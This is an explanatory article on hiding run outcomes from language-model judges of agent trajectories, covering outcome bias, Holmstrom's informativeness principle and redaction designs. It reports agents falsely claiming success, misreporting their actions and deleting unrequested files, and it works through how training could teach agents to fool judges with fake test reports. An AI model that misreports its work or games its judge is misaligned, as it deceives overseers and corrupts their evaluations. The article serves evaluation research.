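# Hiding the outcome from language-model judges of agent runs and plans

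## What a judge of an agent run is shown

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools to read files, run commands, query databases or click through web pages. It chooses each step after seeing what the previous one returned. Because human graders are slow and expensive, developers often use a second language model, known as a judge, to grade the agent's work. The grade may be reported in a benchmark table or used to train the next version of the agent, which then learns to do whatever the judge scores highly. Some developers hide the run's outcome from the judge, hoping it will grade how the agent worked instead of repeating the result.

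Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, reduce a judge to one line:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material under evaluation, C is the accompanying context (mostly the instructions), ⊕ joins the two into a single prompt, and P is the language model that generates the evaluation E. E can be a number on a scale, a yes or no, a choice between two candidates, or a sentence of criticism. Hiding the outcome changes x and C but not P, so any claim about such a judge depends on exactly what its prompt contains.

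### One bug fix, from request to verdict

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from resolved bug reports in open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix. An automatic checker then runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees, as OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the second group, the regression tests, passes on the old code and should still pass afterward. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

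One of the problems involves a bug in requests, a Python library for sending web requests, in the line that converts the name of a request method (GET, POST) to capitals. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding agents arrive at their fixes, compares five successful runs at this problem. In the best run, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o found the line, changed it, wrote a new test for the bug, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its own edit, all in 11 recorded steps. For illustration, we can imagine that the agent also wrote a short plan at the start (find where the library handles method names, repair it, test it) and a final message telling the user that the bug is gone and the tests pass. After the run, the checker ran its hidden tests and recorded the problem as resolved.

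The full record of such a run is its trajectory. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, a test of judges on simulated customer-service runs, writes it as

τ = (g, s₀, …, s_T−1, a), with s_t = (h_t, c_t, o_t)

where g is the goal, a is the final reply, and each step s_t consists of a thought h_t, a tool call c_t and an observation o_t, which is whatever the tool returned. In the bug fix, g is the bug report, a is the closing message, and the output of the agent's test run is one of the observations. The checker's verdict has no place in the formula, since it comes from outside after the agent has stopped. The plan is the course of action that the agent writes down before it acts. A judge can score a plan by itself before anything runs, when there is as yet no outcome to hide.

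A process score rates how the agent did the work. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, had judges rate coding runs from 1 to 5 on grounding, reproduction, attribution, specificity and recovery, and averaged the five ratings. They told the judge to assess the quality of the work, without asking it to predict anything. Other researchers ask their judges about success. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, studied whether a language model can tell if a web agent did what the user requested. The two kinds of judge are easy to confuse because they may read the same text. If a developer uses either kind of score in training, it becomes a reward, a number that training adjusts the agent to increase.

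### Where the outcome appears

A developer who wants to hide the result from the judge has five places to check. The most obvious is the terminal verdict, the automatic checker's report of how the run ended. For the requests bug, the verdict is the single word "resolved". Yan and colleagues had their agents write a test that exposes a known bug, and their checker reported whether the submitted test ran and whether it failed on the buggy code, as it should.

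Test output during the run contains much of the same information. The agent that repaired requests ran tests before it finished, so their results appear in the middle of the trajectory. Yan and colleagues gave their agents a tool that runs a draft test on the buggy code and returns the raw output, and their checker later runs the submitted test on the same code. A judge that isn't shown the verdict could therefore often infer it from the agent's last use of the tool.

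A judge may also be shown the last state of the environment, such as the repository as the agent left it, the database after a refund, or the web page on the screen when the agent stopped. Lù and colleagues define a trajectory as ending with a final observation of the browser, and most of their judges received that observation as a screenshot or as a text rendering of the page's structure. Such a judge isn't told that the agent succeeded, but it can look for evidence of success in the final state.

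The final answer can also reveal the result. Lù and colleagues cite a question about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. If an agent answers that it is Acadia, a judge that knows some geography can tell that the answer is right without seeing the verdict. The official checker for that task accepted only the bare name of the park, so it rejected a correct answer written as a full sentence. In the bug fix, the final answer is the edit itself, and a judge that is good enough at programming may see that it works.

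The last item is the agent's own claim of success, which may be false. In one office-software task that Lù and colleagues examined, the agent repeatedly failed to apply the search filter the user wanted, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and passed the run. Removing the verdict but not such claims leaves the judge with the less trustworthy of the two reports of the outcome.

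A reference solution differs from all of these. It is a known correct answer or fix that the developer gives to the judge, and it is the same whether the agent succeeds or fails. In SWE-bench, it is the repair that the project's human programmers wrote, known as the gold patch. A judge can compare the agent's edit with the gold patch and draw its own conclusion about the outcome, but a developer can disclose either the outcome or the reference solution without the other. Yan and colleagues therefore tested the two separately, and they note that both disclosures are defaults in current evaluation software. In *Beyond Task Completion*, for instance, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) audited customer-service agents with a judge that received the task's ground-truth information along with the transcript.

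### Three judges of the same run

An outcome-masked judge is not shown the outcome. In the simplest design, it reads the whole trajectory of the bug fix but is not told that the checker recorded the bug as resolved. An outcome-informed judge reads both the trajectory and the verdict. Yan and colleagues built theirs by placing the checker's verdict, stated in words, before an otherwise identical text. A reply-only judge reads only the bug report and the closing message.

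| Part of the bug-fix run | Outcome-masked judge | Outcome-informed judge | Reply-only judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report | yes | yes | yes |
| Plan, reasoning, tool calls | yes | yes | no |
| Test output during the run | yes, unless the developer cuts it | yes | no |
| Closing message | usually | yes | yes |
| Checker's verdict | no | yes | no |

As the middle rows suggest, a developer may remove only the verdict or also cut tool outputs, closing messages and anything else that hints at the result. But each cut removes material that a judge might need to assess the process.

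Mohammadi calls the reply-only judge an outcome judge, although it never sees the end state, only the agent's account of it. In his example, a store requires an eligibility check before a refund, and an agent skips the check but refunds the correct amount. Its reply to the customer is word for word what it would have been had it followed the procedure, so no judge that reads only the request and the reply can distinguish the two runs.

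### Sound work and successful work

This matters because sound work sometimes fails and unsound work sometimes succeeds. Process and outcome matched in the GPT-4o run on the requests bug, where careful work led to a fix that passed. Sahoo and colleagues gave that run 88 points out of 100. A fixed program, not a language model, assigns their points by comparing the order in which an agent explores, edits and tests with the order in other successful runs at the same problem.

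Unsound work can also succeed. On the same bug, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made one edit in a four-step run and stopped without testing it. The run scored 33 but received the same credit on SWE-bench as the careful run. Among 1,136 successful runs by eight models, Sahoo and colleagues classed 20.2% as ideal, 69.1% as solid and 10.7% as lucky, meaning the agent reached a passing fix through blind retries, missing checks or similar disorder. However, 15 of the 122 lucky runs took an unusual but valid route, and leaving them out lowers the lucky share to 9.4%. In customer service, Cao and colleagues report that between 27% and 78% of the successes they audited, depending on the model and the type of task, contained a hidden violation such as a broken policy or an invented fact. The two sets of figures do not measure the same thing, because Cao and colleagues use a stricter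 standard, under which one violation of any kind disqualifies a run, and a language model did most of their auditing.

An agent's work can be sound and still fail the tests. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The bug report is a request for diagrams that take account of type annotations. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the report, so an agent that solves the problem under any other name fails at the import. OpenAI's reviewers found over-strict tests like these in 35.5% of the 138 problems they audited. They had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so the share in the whole benchmark is presumably lower. Milder cases are common. Sahoo and colleagues judged that in 54.9% of failed runs, the agent had followed a reasonable strategy and gone wrong at one particular point.

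The remaining combination is unsound work that fails. A user asked a web agent built on the model Qwen2.5-VL to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item of the first row and wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one. (The judge in that case, one of those that Lù and colleagues examined, accepted the agent's word for it.)

The pylint problem shows that the outcome given to a judge is only a checker's verdict, and checkers can also be too lenient. OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, are broken, some because their tests cover so little that an incomplete fix passes. The tests for the requests bug may also be too lenient. Sahoo and colleagues describe one of the five passing runs, by GPT-5.3-Codex, as writing a script to reproduce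 the bug without editing the library's source. Under SWE-bench's rules, at least one hidden test should fail on unrepaired code, so either Sahoo and colleagues' program missed an edit or the checker passes code that still has the bug. If the checker passes such code, the "resolved" label is weak evidence about all five runs.

### What the scores are for

Researchers report judges' scores as a measure of how good an agent is, particularly on tasks for which nobody has written a checker. Developers can have an agent attempt a task several times and keep the attempt the judge scores highest. They also train models on the scores, either by having a model imitate highly rated runs or by using the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behavior more likely.

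Errors do the most damage in training. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, all on models from 2025 or earlier, and none reached 70% precision. At least three in ten of the runs each judge approved had therefore failed according to human experts, and a model that imitates the approved runs imitates those failures too. Selecting runs by the checker's verdict has a different weakness. Sahoo and colleagues point out that well-known collections of training runs for coding agents commonly keep whatever passed, so the untested four-step edit would count as being as good an example as the careful repair. This is a natural worry, but they have not yet shown that a model trained on better-selected runs performs better.

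A judge that knows the verdict might reintroduce the same weakness. People tend to rate a decision more kindly when it happened to turn out well, which psychologists call outcome bias, and a judge with that habit would repeat the checker's verdict and label it a process score. Masking is an attempt to prevent this. Whether it succeeds depends partly on whether scores given without the outcome reward sound process or whatever looks like it on the page, such as a tidy plan and a confident closing message. Masking also withholds useful evidence, since a failed test is often the best evidence that an earlier step was a mistake. Without the outcome, the judge has to find the mistake by reading.

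## When a result is evidence about the quality of a decision

Hiding the outcome from a judge removes any evidence the outcome gives about the quality of the work. The more results depend on luck rather than on the decisions behind them, the less evidence is lost. Psychologists and economists studied this problem with doctors, gamblers and hired workers long before anyone graded AI agents. Psychologists mostly warn against judging a decision by its result, but economists have a theorem that an employer should tie pay to every sign of effort, and results are usually one of those signs.

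### Decisions and luck

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 40 people to rate the thinking behind a series of gambles. In one of them, a man can have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. He takes the gamble, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, the raters gave his decision an average of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They knew that a fair roulette wheel determined the result and that the man had no information they lacked, so his thinking was the same in both cases. Baron and Hershey quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote that a decision is a bet and that its quality depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

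People make this error even when they reject it in principle. After an earlier experiment with medical decisions, Baron and Hershey asked eight subjects whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, yet they had rated successful decisions higher than identical ones that failed. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of that experiment with 692 people and again found the bias among those who said outcomes should not matter.

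Hiding the result can help. In an experiment in Brownback and Kuhn's *Understanding Outcome Bias* (2019), one student (the agent) could spend money to raise another student's (the principal's) chance of winning a prize. The principal saw exactly how much the agent had spent and could then pay to punish the agent. Principals who already knew whether they had won punished bad luck as heavily as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. When principals learned the result only after deciding, their punishments were twice as responsive to effort. The second group worked much like an outcome-masked judge, but had the large advantage of seeing effort perfectly, so the result could give them no further information about it.

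When principals could see the result for free before deciding, nearly 90% chose to look, and 30% were willing to pay to see it. Agents who controlled the information were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad luck. An AI agent's closing message gives it similar control over the information the judge gets about the result.

Besides adding noise, overweighting results can encourage worse decisions. Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, designed an experiment in which an agent picks one of two lotteries on behalf of a principal, who sees what both lotteries paid and decides whether to award a bonus. Loewenfeld's model predicts that principals can encourage the worse choice if it is more likely to pay more. For example, suppose a number from 1 to 10 is drawn at random. Lottery B pays that number in dollars. Lottery A pays one dollar less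 than the number, except that it pays $11 on a draw of 1. Lottery A is better, since its ten possible prizes are $1 to $9 and $11, while B's are $1 to $10. But B pays more on nine draws out of ten, so a principal who rewards whichever choice paid more will teach agents to pick B. Similarly, a coding agent that skips a backup before altering a database usually saves a little time but occasionally loses all the data.

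### What a failure can reveal

Baron and Hershey distinguish between information that only the decision maker had, information that only the evaluator has, and information that both have. A result is fair evidence about a decision when it gives the evaluator a clue about something only the decision maker knew. After a space-shuttle accident, for instance, an outsider who knows nothing else can reasonably suspect that someone decided badly. Results also give information about the odds in similar cases. Drawing cards from a deck of unknown makeup can show how many are red, but drawing from an ordinary deck adds nothing because the proportion is already known. The raters in the roulette experiment also knew the odds already, so the results gave them no new information about those odds.

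Showing that people judge decisions by their results isn't enough to show that they are biased. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticized other research on these grounds, saying it had failed to establish that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on "a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent", and that researchers can study judgment by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias. Here, affirming the consequent would mean reasoning that because bad decisions lead to failure, a failure must come from a bad decision. Lipshitz's charge is right against anyone who treats a failure as proof of a bad decision. But a failure is still evidence of a bad decision as long as bad decisions fail more often than good ones, and the only possible error is in how much weight to give that evidence.

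The judge of an AI agent's run is unusual in that the agent has few facts the judge could not also have, because the trajectory contains nearly everything the agent read and wrote. But the judge can still overlook things. Baron and Hershey's raters had a paragraph to read, whereas a trajectory may run to hundreds of steps, and a judge that is not good enough at programming may not recognize a bad edit. A failed test may therefore be evidence that the judge missed something. It may also have no bearing on the quality of the agent's decisions, as in the pylint problem, where the hidden tests required a function name that was not in the bug report.

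### How far a result should move the judge

An example with invented numbers gives a sense of the right strength. Suppose that sound runs succeed 70% of the time and unsound runs 40%, and that the two are equally common. A judge reads each run without the result and classifies it correctly 80% of the time. Its mistakes have nothing to do with how the run ended. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives

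odds of sound work after the result = odds before × P(result | sound) / P(result | unsound)

If the judge reads a run as sound, the probability that it is sound is 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. Unsound runs fail 60% of the time and sound runs 30%, so if the judge then learns that the run failed, it should halve the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. If it learns that the run succeeded, it should multiply the original odds by 70/40, which gives 7 to 1, a probability of 0.875.

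Either way, the judge should still call the run sound. For a run that the judge reads as unsound, a success raises the probability of sound work only from 0.20 to 0.30, so the verdict should stay "unsound". A judge that sees the result and weighs it correctly therefore returns the same verdicts as the masked judge. Both are right 80% of the time, and seeing the result improves only the judge's confidence.

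Suppose the judge overreacts to failures, treating them as six times as likely under unsound work when they are really twice as likely. The odds that the work was sound fall from 4:1 to 4:6, a probability of 0.40. The judge then calls every failed run unsound, whatever it read, and its accuracy drops to 74%. If it also overreacts to successes by the same factor, its verdict always matches the checker's result, which is right about soundness only 65% of the time (70% of sound runs pass and 60% of unsound runs fail).

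The more accurately a judge assesses a run by reading it, the less the result adds. The table shows the probability that a run is sound once the judge has read it as sound, assuming the judge weighs the result correctly.

| Accuracy of the judge's reading | Result hidden | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.875 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

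At 99%, the result barely matters. At 65%, a failure should tip the verdict, and masking does some harm.

The weakest assumption is that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the result. Suppose the unsound runs that the judge misses tend to contain serious, hard-to-see faults and fail 90% of the time. A failure should then cut the odds that the work is sound to a third of their previous value, which lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.57. If the judge instead misses only trivial faults that cause no extra failures, the result should not change that probability. To give the result the right weight, a developer has to find out which faults the judge misses, and an overall accuracy figure won't show that.

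### The informativeness principle

The strongest argument against masking comes from the economics of employment. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an employer, the principal, who hires a worker, the agent, and cannot see how hard the worker tries. Effort and chance together determine a payoff x. The employer can base pay on x alone or also use a second signal y, such as a supervisor's report. Holmstrom asks when y is worth using, and his answer is that y improves the contract for both sides if and only if it is informative about effort. The signal is uninformative only if

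f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

where f is the probability of seeing x and y together when the worker's effort is a. On the right, effort appears only in h, which does not contain y. Once the employer knows x, in other words, y has nothing further to reveal about effort. In every other case the employer should use y "regardless of how noisy it is", as long as it costs nothing to obtain and administer. Economists call this the informativeness principle. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, they widely regard it as the most robust result in the theory of moral hazard, the problem of giving incentives for effort that the employer cannot see.

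For agent runs, the judge's reading is the existing evidence and the outcome is the extra signal. The outcome would add no information if the reading were perfect, but when the reading is 80% accurate, a failure halves the odds that the work was sound. By Holmstrom's principle, a reward for sound work should therefore take the outcome into account, and a developer who hides the outcome from the judge discards evidence.

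But Holmstrom also derives how much weight each piece of evidence should have:

G′(x − s) / U′(s) = λ + μ · f_a(x, y; a) / f(x, y; a)

Here s is the worker's pay, G′ and U′ are the values that the employer and the worker place on one more dollar, and λ and μ are constants. The term f_a is the rate at which the probability f changes as effort rises, so f_a/f measures how strongly the evidence points toward more effort or less. If the evidence contains no information about effort, the last term is zero and pay should depend only on how the two sides best share risk. Holmstrom's example is a natural disaster that destroys a crop, for which the farm workers should bear no blame. The principle therefore does not justify outcome bias, because an employer who cuts pay after every bad harvest gives an informative signal the wrong weight.

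Holmstrom's employer can give a signal the right weight because the employer knows f, the probability of each result at each level of effort. A language-model judge told "the run failed" doesn't have these probabilities, and the developer can't easily adjust how strongly it reacts. Holmstrom notes that if the employer can choose only among a limited class of contracts, an informative signal may not improve any of them. The principle also doesn't establish how much a signal is worth. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb describe conditions under which the gains from a more precise measure of performance fall toward zero.

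The value of better evidence also depends on the worker's attitude to risk. Holmstrom's worker dislikes uncertain pay, and better evidence lets the employer reward effort without exposing the worker to so much luck. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring has no value if the worker is risk neutral, meaning that the worker cares only about average pay, because such a worker can bear the whole result, good or bad. Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to maximize its average reward, so the agent resembles the risk-neutral worker. On this reasoning, a developer who cares only about success, and who has unlimited runs and a reliable checker, could reward success and ignore process. In practice, runs are limited, checkers make mistakes, and some developers want sound work for its own sake. When runs are limited, noise in the reward matters because it raises the number needed to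 tell good behavior from bad.

### Scores as rewards

The same invented numbers give an idea of the cost of this noise. Suppose first that a run earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Sound runs earn 0.7 on average and unsound runs 0.4. The variance of a reward that is always 0 or 1, with average p, is p(1 − p), which comes to 0.21 for sound runs and 0.24 for unsound ones. A convenient measure of how clearly the reward separates the two is the squared gap between the averages divided by the sum of the variances:

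outcome reward: (0.7 − 0.4)² / (0.21 + 0.24) = 0.20

If the masked judge's verdict is the reward, sound runs earn 0.8 on average and unsound runs 0.2:

masked judge: (0.8 − 0.2)² / (0.16 + 0.16) = 1.125

The number of runs a developer needs is inversely proportional to this measure, so telling sound work from unsound takes about 5.6 times as many runs with the outcome as with the masked judge. For example, for the gap between the averages to be twice its standard error, a developer needs 20 runs of each kind with the outcome and four with the masked judge. The two rewards require the same number of runs when the judge's accuracy is about 65%, which is also how often the outcome alone identifies sound work.

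Adding the outcome to the masked judge's score can still help, as the informativeness principle implies. Because the two kinds of error are independent in this example, the best weighted sum of the two rewards has a value of 1.125 + 0.20 = 1.325, and the developer needs 15% fewer runs than with the masked judge alone. This requires counting a success about 0.36 as much as a favorable reading. If the developer weights the two equally, the value drops to 1.05, below the masked judge's 1.125. The judge that calls every failed run unsound has a value of only 0.72. Masking gives up a modest gain to avoid a larger loss, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how badly the judge or the developer would otherwise misweigh the result.

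### Errors that an agent can learn

Random mistakes by the judge average out over many runs. Language models also make systematic mistakes, such as accepting a false claim of success whenever the agent words it confidently. These do not average out, and training can make them more common.

Suppose that a fifth of the unsound runs end with a detailed report of tests that the agent never ran. The judge approves all of these runs and rejects all the other unsound ones. It still approves 20% of unsound runs and 80% of sound ones, so its accuracy is still 80%, its score on the measure above is still 1.125, and the developer can't detect the problem from these figures. But an unsound run with a false report earns an average reward of 1.0, while a sound run earns 0.8, so the agent learns in training to write false reports. Once all of its unsound runs include one, the judge approves every unsound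 run but only 80% of sound ones, and more training data only reinforces the false reporting.

The outcome reward does not have this weakness, because the checker runs its tests whatever the agent has written. If runs with false reports succeed 40% of the time, like other unsound runs, the outcome still favors sound work by 0.3. A developer could therefore add the outcome to the judge's score as a safeguard, though only a partial one, since an agent may also learn to exploit weak tests. But the weight of 0.36 that worked best against noise would be too low: sound runs would score 1.05 on average and runs with false reports 1.14. Sound work scores higher only if the outcome counts for more than two-thirds as much as the judge's reading. The outcome may therefore deserve more weight during training than its value as evidence about an ordinary run would suggest. Experiments are needed to show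 how often trained agents find such errors in the judge.

### Conditions that favor masking

Hiding the outcome helps most when results are noisy. If instead sound runs succeeded 95% of the time and unsound runs only 5%, a failure would be 19 times likelier under unsound work. A judge with 80% accuracy that had rated a run as sound should then lower its probability that the run was sound from 0.80 to 0.17 after learning that it failed. Hiding the failure would leave the judge confident in a rating that is probably wrong. Tasks with thorough tests and little influence from chance are closer to this case than tasks with disputed or incomplete checkers.

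For masking to help, the judge must also assess the process well. In the 70/40 example, a judge whose accuracy exceeds two-thirds should reach the same verdict with or without the result, so seeing the result can only distract it. Below that level, a failure should sometimes change the verdict. Developers who remove tool outputs along with the result may lower a judge's accuracy below two-thirds. The case for masking is also weaker if the judge would weigh the result sensibly, which researchers can test for each model.

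The last condition is that training does not exploit the judge's errors. A developer can check this by hiding the result from the judge but keeping a record of it. In the example, with sound and unsound runs equally common, the runs that the judge approves succeed 64% of the time and those it rejects succeed 46% of the time. If the agent learns to fool the judge with false reports, the success rate of approved runs will fall toward 40% while the judge's scores rise.

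## Ways of removing the result from the judge's input

The surest way to hide a result from a judge is to ask for the score before the result exists. Showing the judge more of the work may let it infer how the run ended. The table lists the main designs from most to least thorough, using the repair of the requests bug as the example.

| Design | What the judge reads | What still hints at the result |
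|---|---|---|
| Plan only | Bug report and plan | Nothing from the run |
| One step at a time | Everything up to the step it is scoring | Earlier edits and test output |
| Final answer deleted | The run without its closing message | The edit, test output |
| Verdict withheld | The whole run | The edit, test output, closing message |
| Instruction to ignore the result | The whole run and the verdict | The verdict itself |

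### Scoring before the run is over

Showing the judge only the plan hides the outcome, but it also hides whether the agent followed the plan. On the requests bug, the agent that stopped after one untested edit would have earned the same score as the careful agent if it had written the same plan.

A judge that assesses a run one step at a time sees some of the execution. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three judges looked for errors in runs by customer-service and data-science agents. For each step, the judge received the agent's list of tools, the conversation so far (including what earlier tool calls had returned) and the step itself. It did not see later steps or its own verdicts on earlier ones. The prompt asked for some reasoning, a short criticism and a label, which was either a type of error or "none". It also told the judge to assume that an agent that promises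 to do something will do it in the next step, unless the run is ending. Without that rule, a judge that can't see later steps might penalize the agent for not having done something it was about to do.

In the bug fix, such a judge would assess the edit before any test had run on it. It would then assess the agent's decision to run the tests, seeing the command but not the output. By the closing message, it would have read the test results, so the design hides the outcome better for early steps than for late ones.

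Three professional data scientists reviewed the 1,131 errors that the judges in *Counsel* flagged. They agreed with the location of the error in 75% of cases, and with both the location and the explanation in 49%. They reviewed only flagged errors, so these figures don't show how many errors the judges missed. The reviewers could also see the whole run, including everything that happened after the flagged step. This helps them recognize real errors, but it also exposes them to outcome bias.

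A simpler variant cuts the run once. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) compares two judges that use the same model and the same scoring instructions. One reads the full record and the outcome, and the other reads only the first 60% of the record, without the outcome. Because the cut always comes at 60%, the researchers can't choose a point that favors their hypothesis, even unintentionally. But the second judge loses both the outcome and the last 40% of the work, so if the two judges disagree, either loss could be the cause.

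### Deleting the final answer

In *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 18 models on 1,500 questions about images that contain text, such as receipts, forms and charts. Each response is a set of numbered reasoning steps followed by a line with the final answer, not an agent run. A program grades the answer, and GPT-5.4 separately judges the reasoning on four yes-or-no criteria: whether it takes the right general approach, rests on evidence in the image, covers the necessary steps and avoids inventing anything. The process score is the share of these criteria that the reasoning meets.

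The judge receives the following:

- the image and the question
- the type of reasoning the question calls for and the kind of document it concerns
- the answer format and the scoring rule
- reference reasoning steps, which outline a correct solution
- the model's reasoning, with the final-answer line removed

The judge does not receive the correct answer, the model's extracted answer or the program's grade. The prompt also tells it not to consider whether the answer is right, and describes the reference steps as "a process outline for this sample, not an answer key".

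The reference steps can reveal the correct answer to the judge. One question asks for the total of some unlisted discounts on a receipt, and the last reference step subtracts $16.00 from $18.82 to get the correct answer, $2.82. Another question asks when a network of laboratories first met three conditions. The reference steps end with March 22, while the third step of the model's reasoning gives March 16. Deleting the model's last line leaves both dates in the prompt, so the judge could easily conclude that the model's answer was wrong.

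The judge nevertheless gave this reasoning full marks, which suggests that it either followed the instruction to ignore correctness or failed to detect the conflict. Arguably it should have deducted a mark, because according to Li and colleagues the model had relied on the wrong entry in a timeline. The wrong answer and the flaw in the reasoning were the same mistake, so any deletion that hid one would also have hidden the other.

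Li and colleagues also had three doctoral students rate 300 pieces of reasoning, half of which had led to correct answers. The students worked from the same redacted material as the judge, and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with their majority rating. When the judge didn't have the reference steps, the correlation fell to 0.82. The reference steps therefore seem to help, but some of the agreement may come from the judge and the students relying on the same outline.

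### Giving the result to a different judge

A developer can send the result to a second judge instead of discarding it. In *JustDiag!*, Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for a system of agents that investigates data center failures. They tested the system on 66 real incidents. Their outcome judge compares the system's final diagnosis with a reference account based on engineers' analysis. Their process judge reads a structured summary of the investigation, containing the leading explanation, alternatives, supporting findings, conflicts between them, missing evidence and recommended next checks. It scores how well the system used evidence, handled alternatives and contradictions, left a traceable record and acknowledged uncertainty.

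In a trial on ten incidents, Bi and colleagues switched off the feature that ties each finding to evidence. The process score fell from 53.8 to 35.4 out of 100, while the outcome score fell only from 53.6 to 49.1. The sample is small, but the process judge was evidently not just repeating the outcome judge's scores.

Still, the separation is incomplete. The outcome judge also reads about alternatives and conflicts, and the process judge reads the leading explanation, which is more or less the final diagnosis. The process judge also sees how the system classified its own ending, for example as "resolved" or "stalled". This label can mislead a judge that treats it as the outcome, just as a coding agent's claim that the tests pass can. In one incident, the system's leading explanation was a flood of connections, which matched the reference account, but the system labeled the case "stalled".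 In another, its leading explanation was disk writes and it labeled the case "resolved", but the cause in the reference account was a burst of network traffic.

Replacing the raw record with a summary has another drawback. Two outside systems that did not produce such summaries scored below 10 on process but above 40 on outcome. Bi and colleagues caution that the low process scores may reflect the missing summaries rather than an inability to reach a plausible diagnosis.

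### Withholding the verdict, or only discounting it

The smallest deletion removes only the checker's verdict, as Yan and colleagues did with their masked judge of coding runs. Because the rest of the text stays the same, any difference between the judge's scores with and without the verdict comes from the verdict. However, the agent's own tests may still reveal the result.

A developer can also leave the result in the judge's input and tell the judge to ignore it. This preserves all the evidence, but it depends on the judge's ability to comply. Baron and Hershey's subjects let results influence their ratings even when they agreed that results shouldn't matter.

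Another remedy that deletes nothing is to change the order of the questions. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, used a judge to choose which runs by a strong web agent a smaller model should imitate. The judge reads the goal, some hints about what success would look like, each action with the agent's reasoning, a text version of the final page, and the first and last screenshots. It then answers four questions:

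1. Did the agent loop without making progress?
2. Did it take unnecessary actions with unintended side effects?
3. How close to optimal was its performance?
4. Did it succeed?

A language model's earlier answers can influence its later ones. Asking about success last makes the judge consider possible problems before it gives a verdict, which Lù and Reddy argue reduces confirmation bias. It should also stop a written verdict of success from influencing the first three answers. But the last screenshot is in the prompt from the start, so it can influence the first answer as easily as the last.

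In Lù and Reddy's test of the judge as a whole, a student model trained on the runs the judge approved completed 41.5% of test tasks, against 37.0% for one trained on all the runs. They also tested the hints, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the question order. Only the judge's answer about success determines which runs the student imitates, so a run with harmful side effects stays in the training data if the judge calls it successful.

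### Hiding the process instead

Some developers instead show the judge the result but not the steps. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers. Their judge sees the task, the agent's output, a log of the changes the agent made and one criterion, but not the trajectory, and decides whether the output meets the criterion. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the models tested, and Vidgen and colleagues argue that hiding the trajectories makes it less likely to favor its own runs.

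The judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 labels. This is far better than the judges in *Counsel* did, but this judge had easier decisions to make, since each criterion is a short statement that is either true or false of the output. One task, for instance, is to give a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. An agent that guessed the correct ratio would receive the same grade as one that calculated it. In 36 of the 30,720 runs, the agent deleted files although no task called for it. The log of changes could reveal such a deletion, but the deletion would lower the grade only if a criterion covered it.

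### Redacting the bug fix

Suppose a developer wants a judge to assess the 11-step GPT-4o run on the requests bug without learning that it passed. A thorough redaction would go roughly as follows:

1. Delete the checker's verdict, "resolved", including any copy in a file name or a reward field.
2. Delete the closing message.
3. Replace the output of the test run with a fixed placeholder, but keep the command that produced it.
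4. Search the agent's later reasoning for mentions of the result. "The tests pass, so I will review the edit" would become "I will review the edit".
5. Remove anything at the end of the record that shows why the run stopped, such as a notice that the agent had reached its step limit, and do the same for every other run.

With the result redacted, the judge would still see the agent find the faulty line, change it, write a new test, run the relevant tests and review its edit. It could therefore still see the difference in quality between this run and the four-step run by Claude Opus 4.6, which contains no test command.

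The deletions would work less well for other pairs. An agent might run the same tests, see them fail, review its edit and stop anyway. With the third deletion, its record would look the same as the careful agent's, and the judge would miss a serious fault. The second deletion also prevents the judge from checking whether the agent reported its work honestly. A developer who wants the judge to catch these faults has to leave in some of the evidence and accept that the judge will learn more about the result.

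The edit also stays in the record, where it can still reveal the result. Li and colleagues could delete the final answer because it came on its own line after the reasoning, but a judge of code has to read the edit to assess the work.

### What still gives the result away

An agent's behavior after a hidden test result can reveal the result. The agent will probably edit the code again if the tests fail and move on if they pass, so another change to the same line after the placeholder that replaces the result suggests a failure. To hide this, the developer would have to cut the record at the first test, which would also remove any sign of how the agent handled setbacks.

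The way a run stops can reveal the result just as clearly. Vidgen and colleagues count every run of more than 250 steps as a failure. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of how coding agents end their runs, an agent with a recoverable problem fails automatically if it reaches 80 steps or sends three text-only replies in a row. A judge that had these rules could identify such failures from the last few lines of the record, and one without them might still detect that the work breaks off in the middle.

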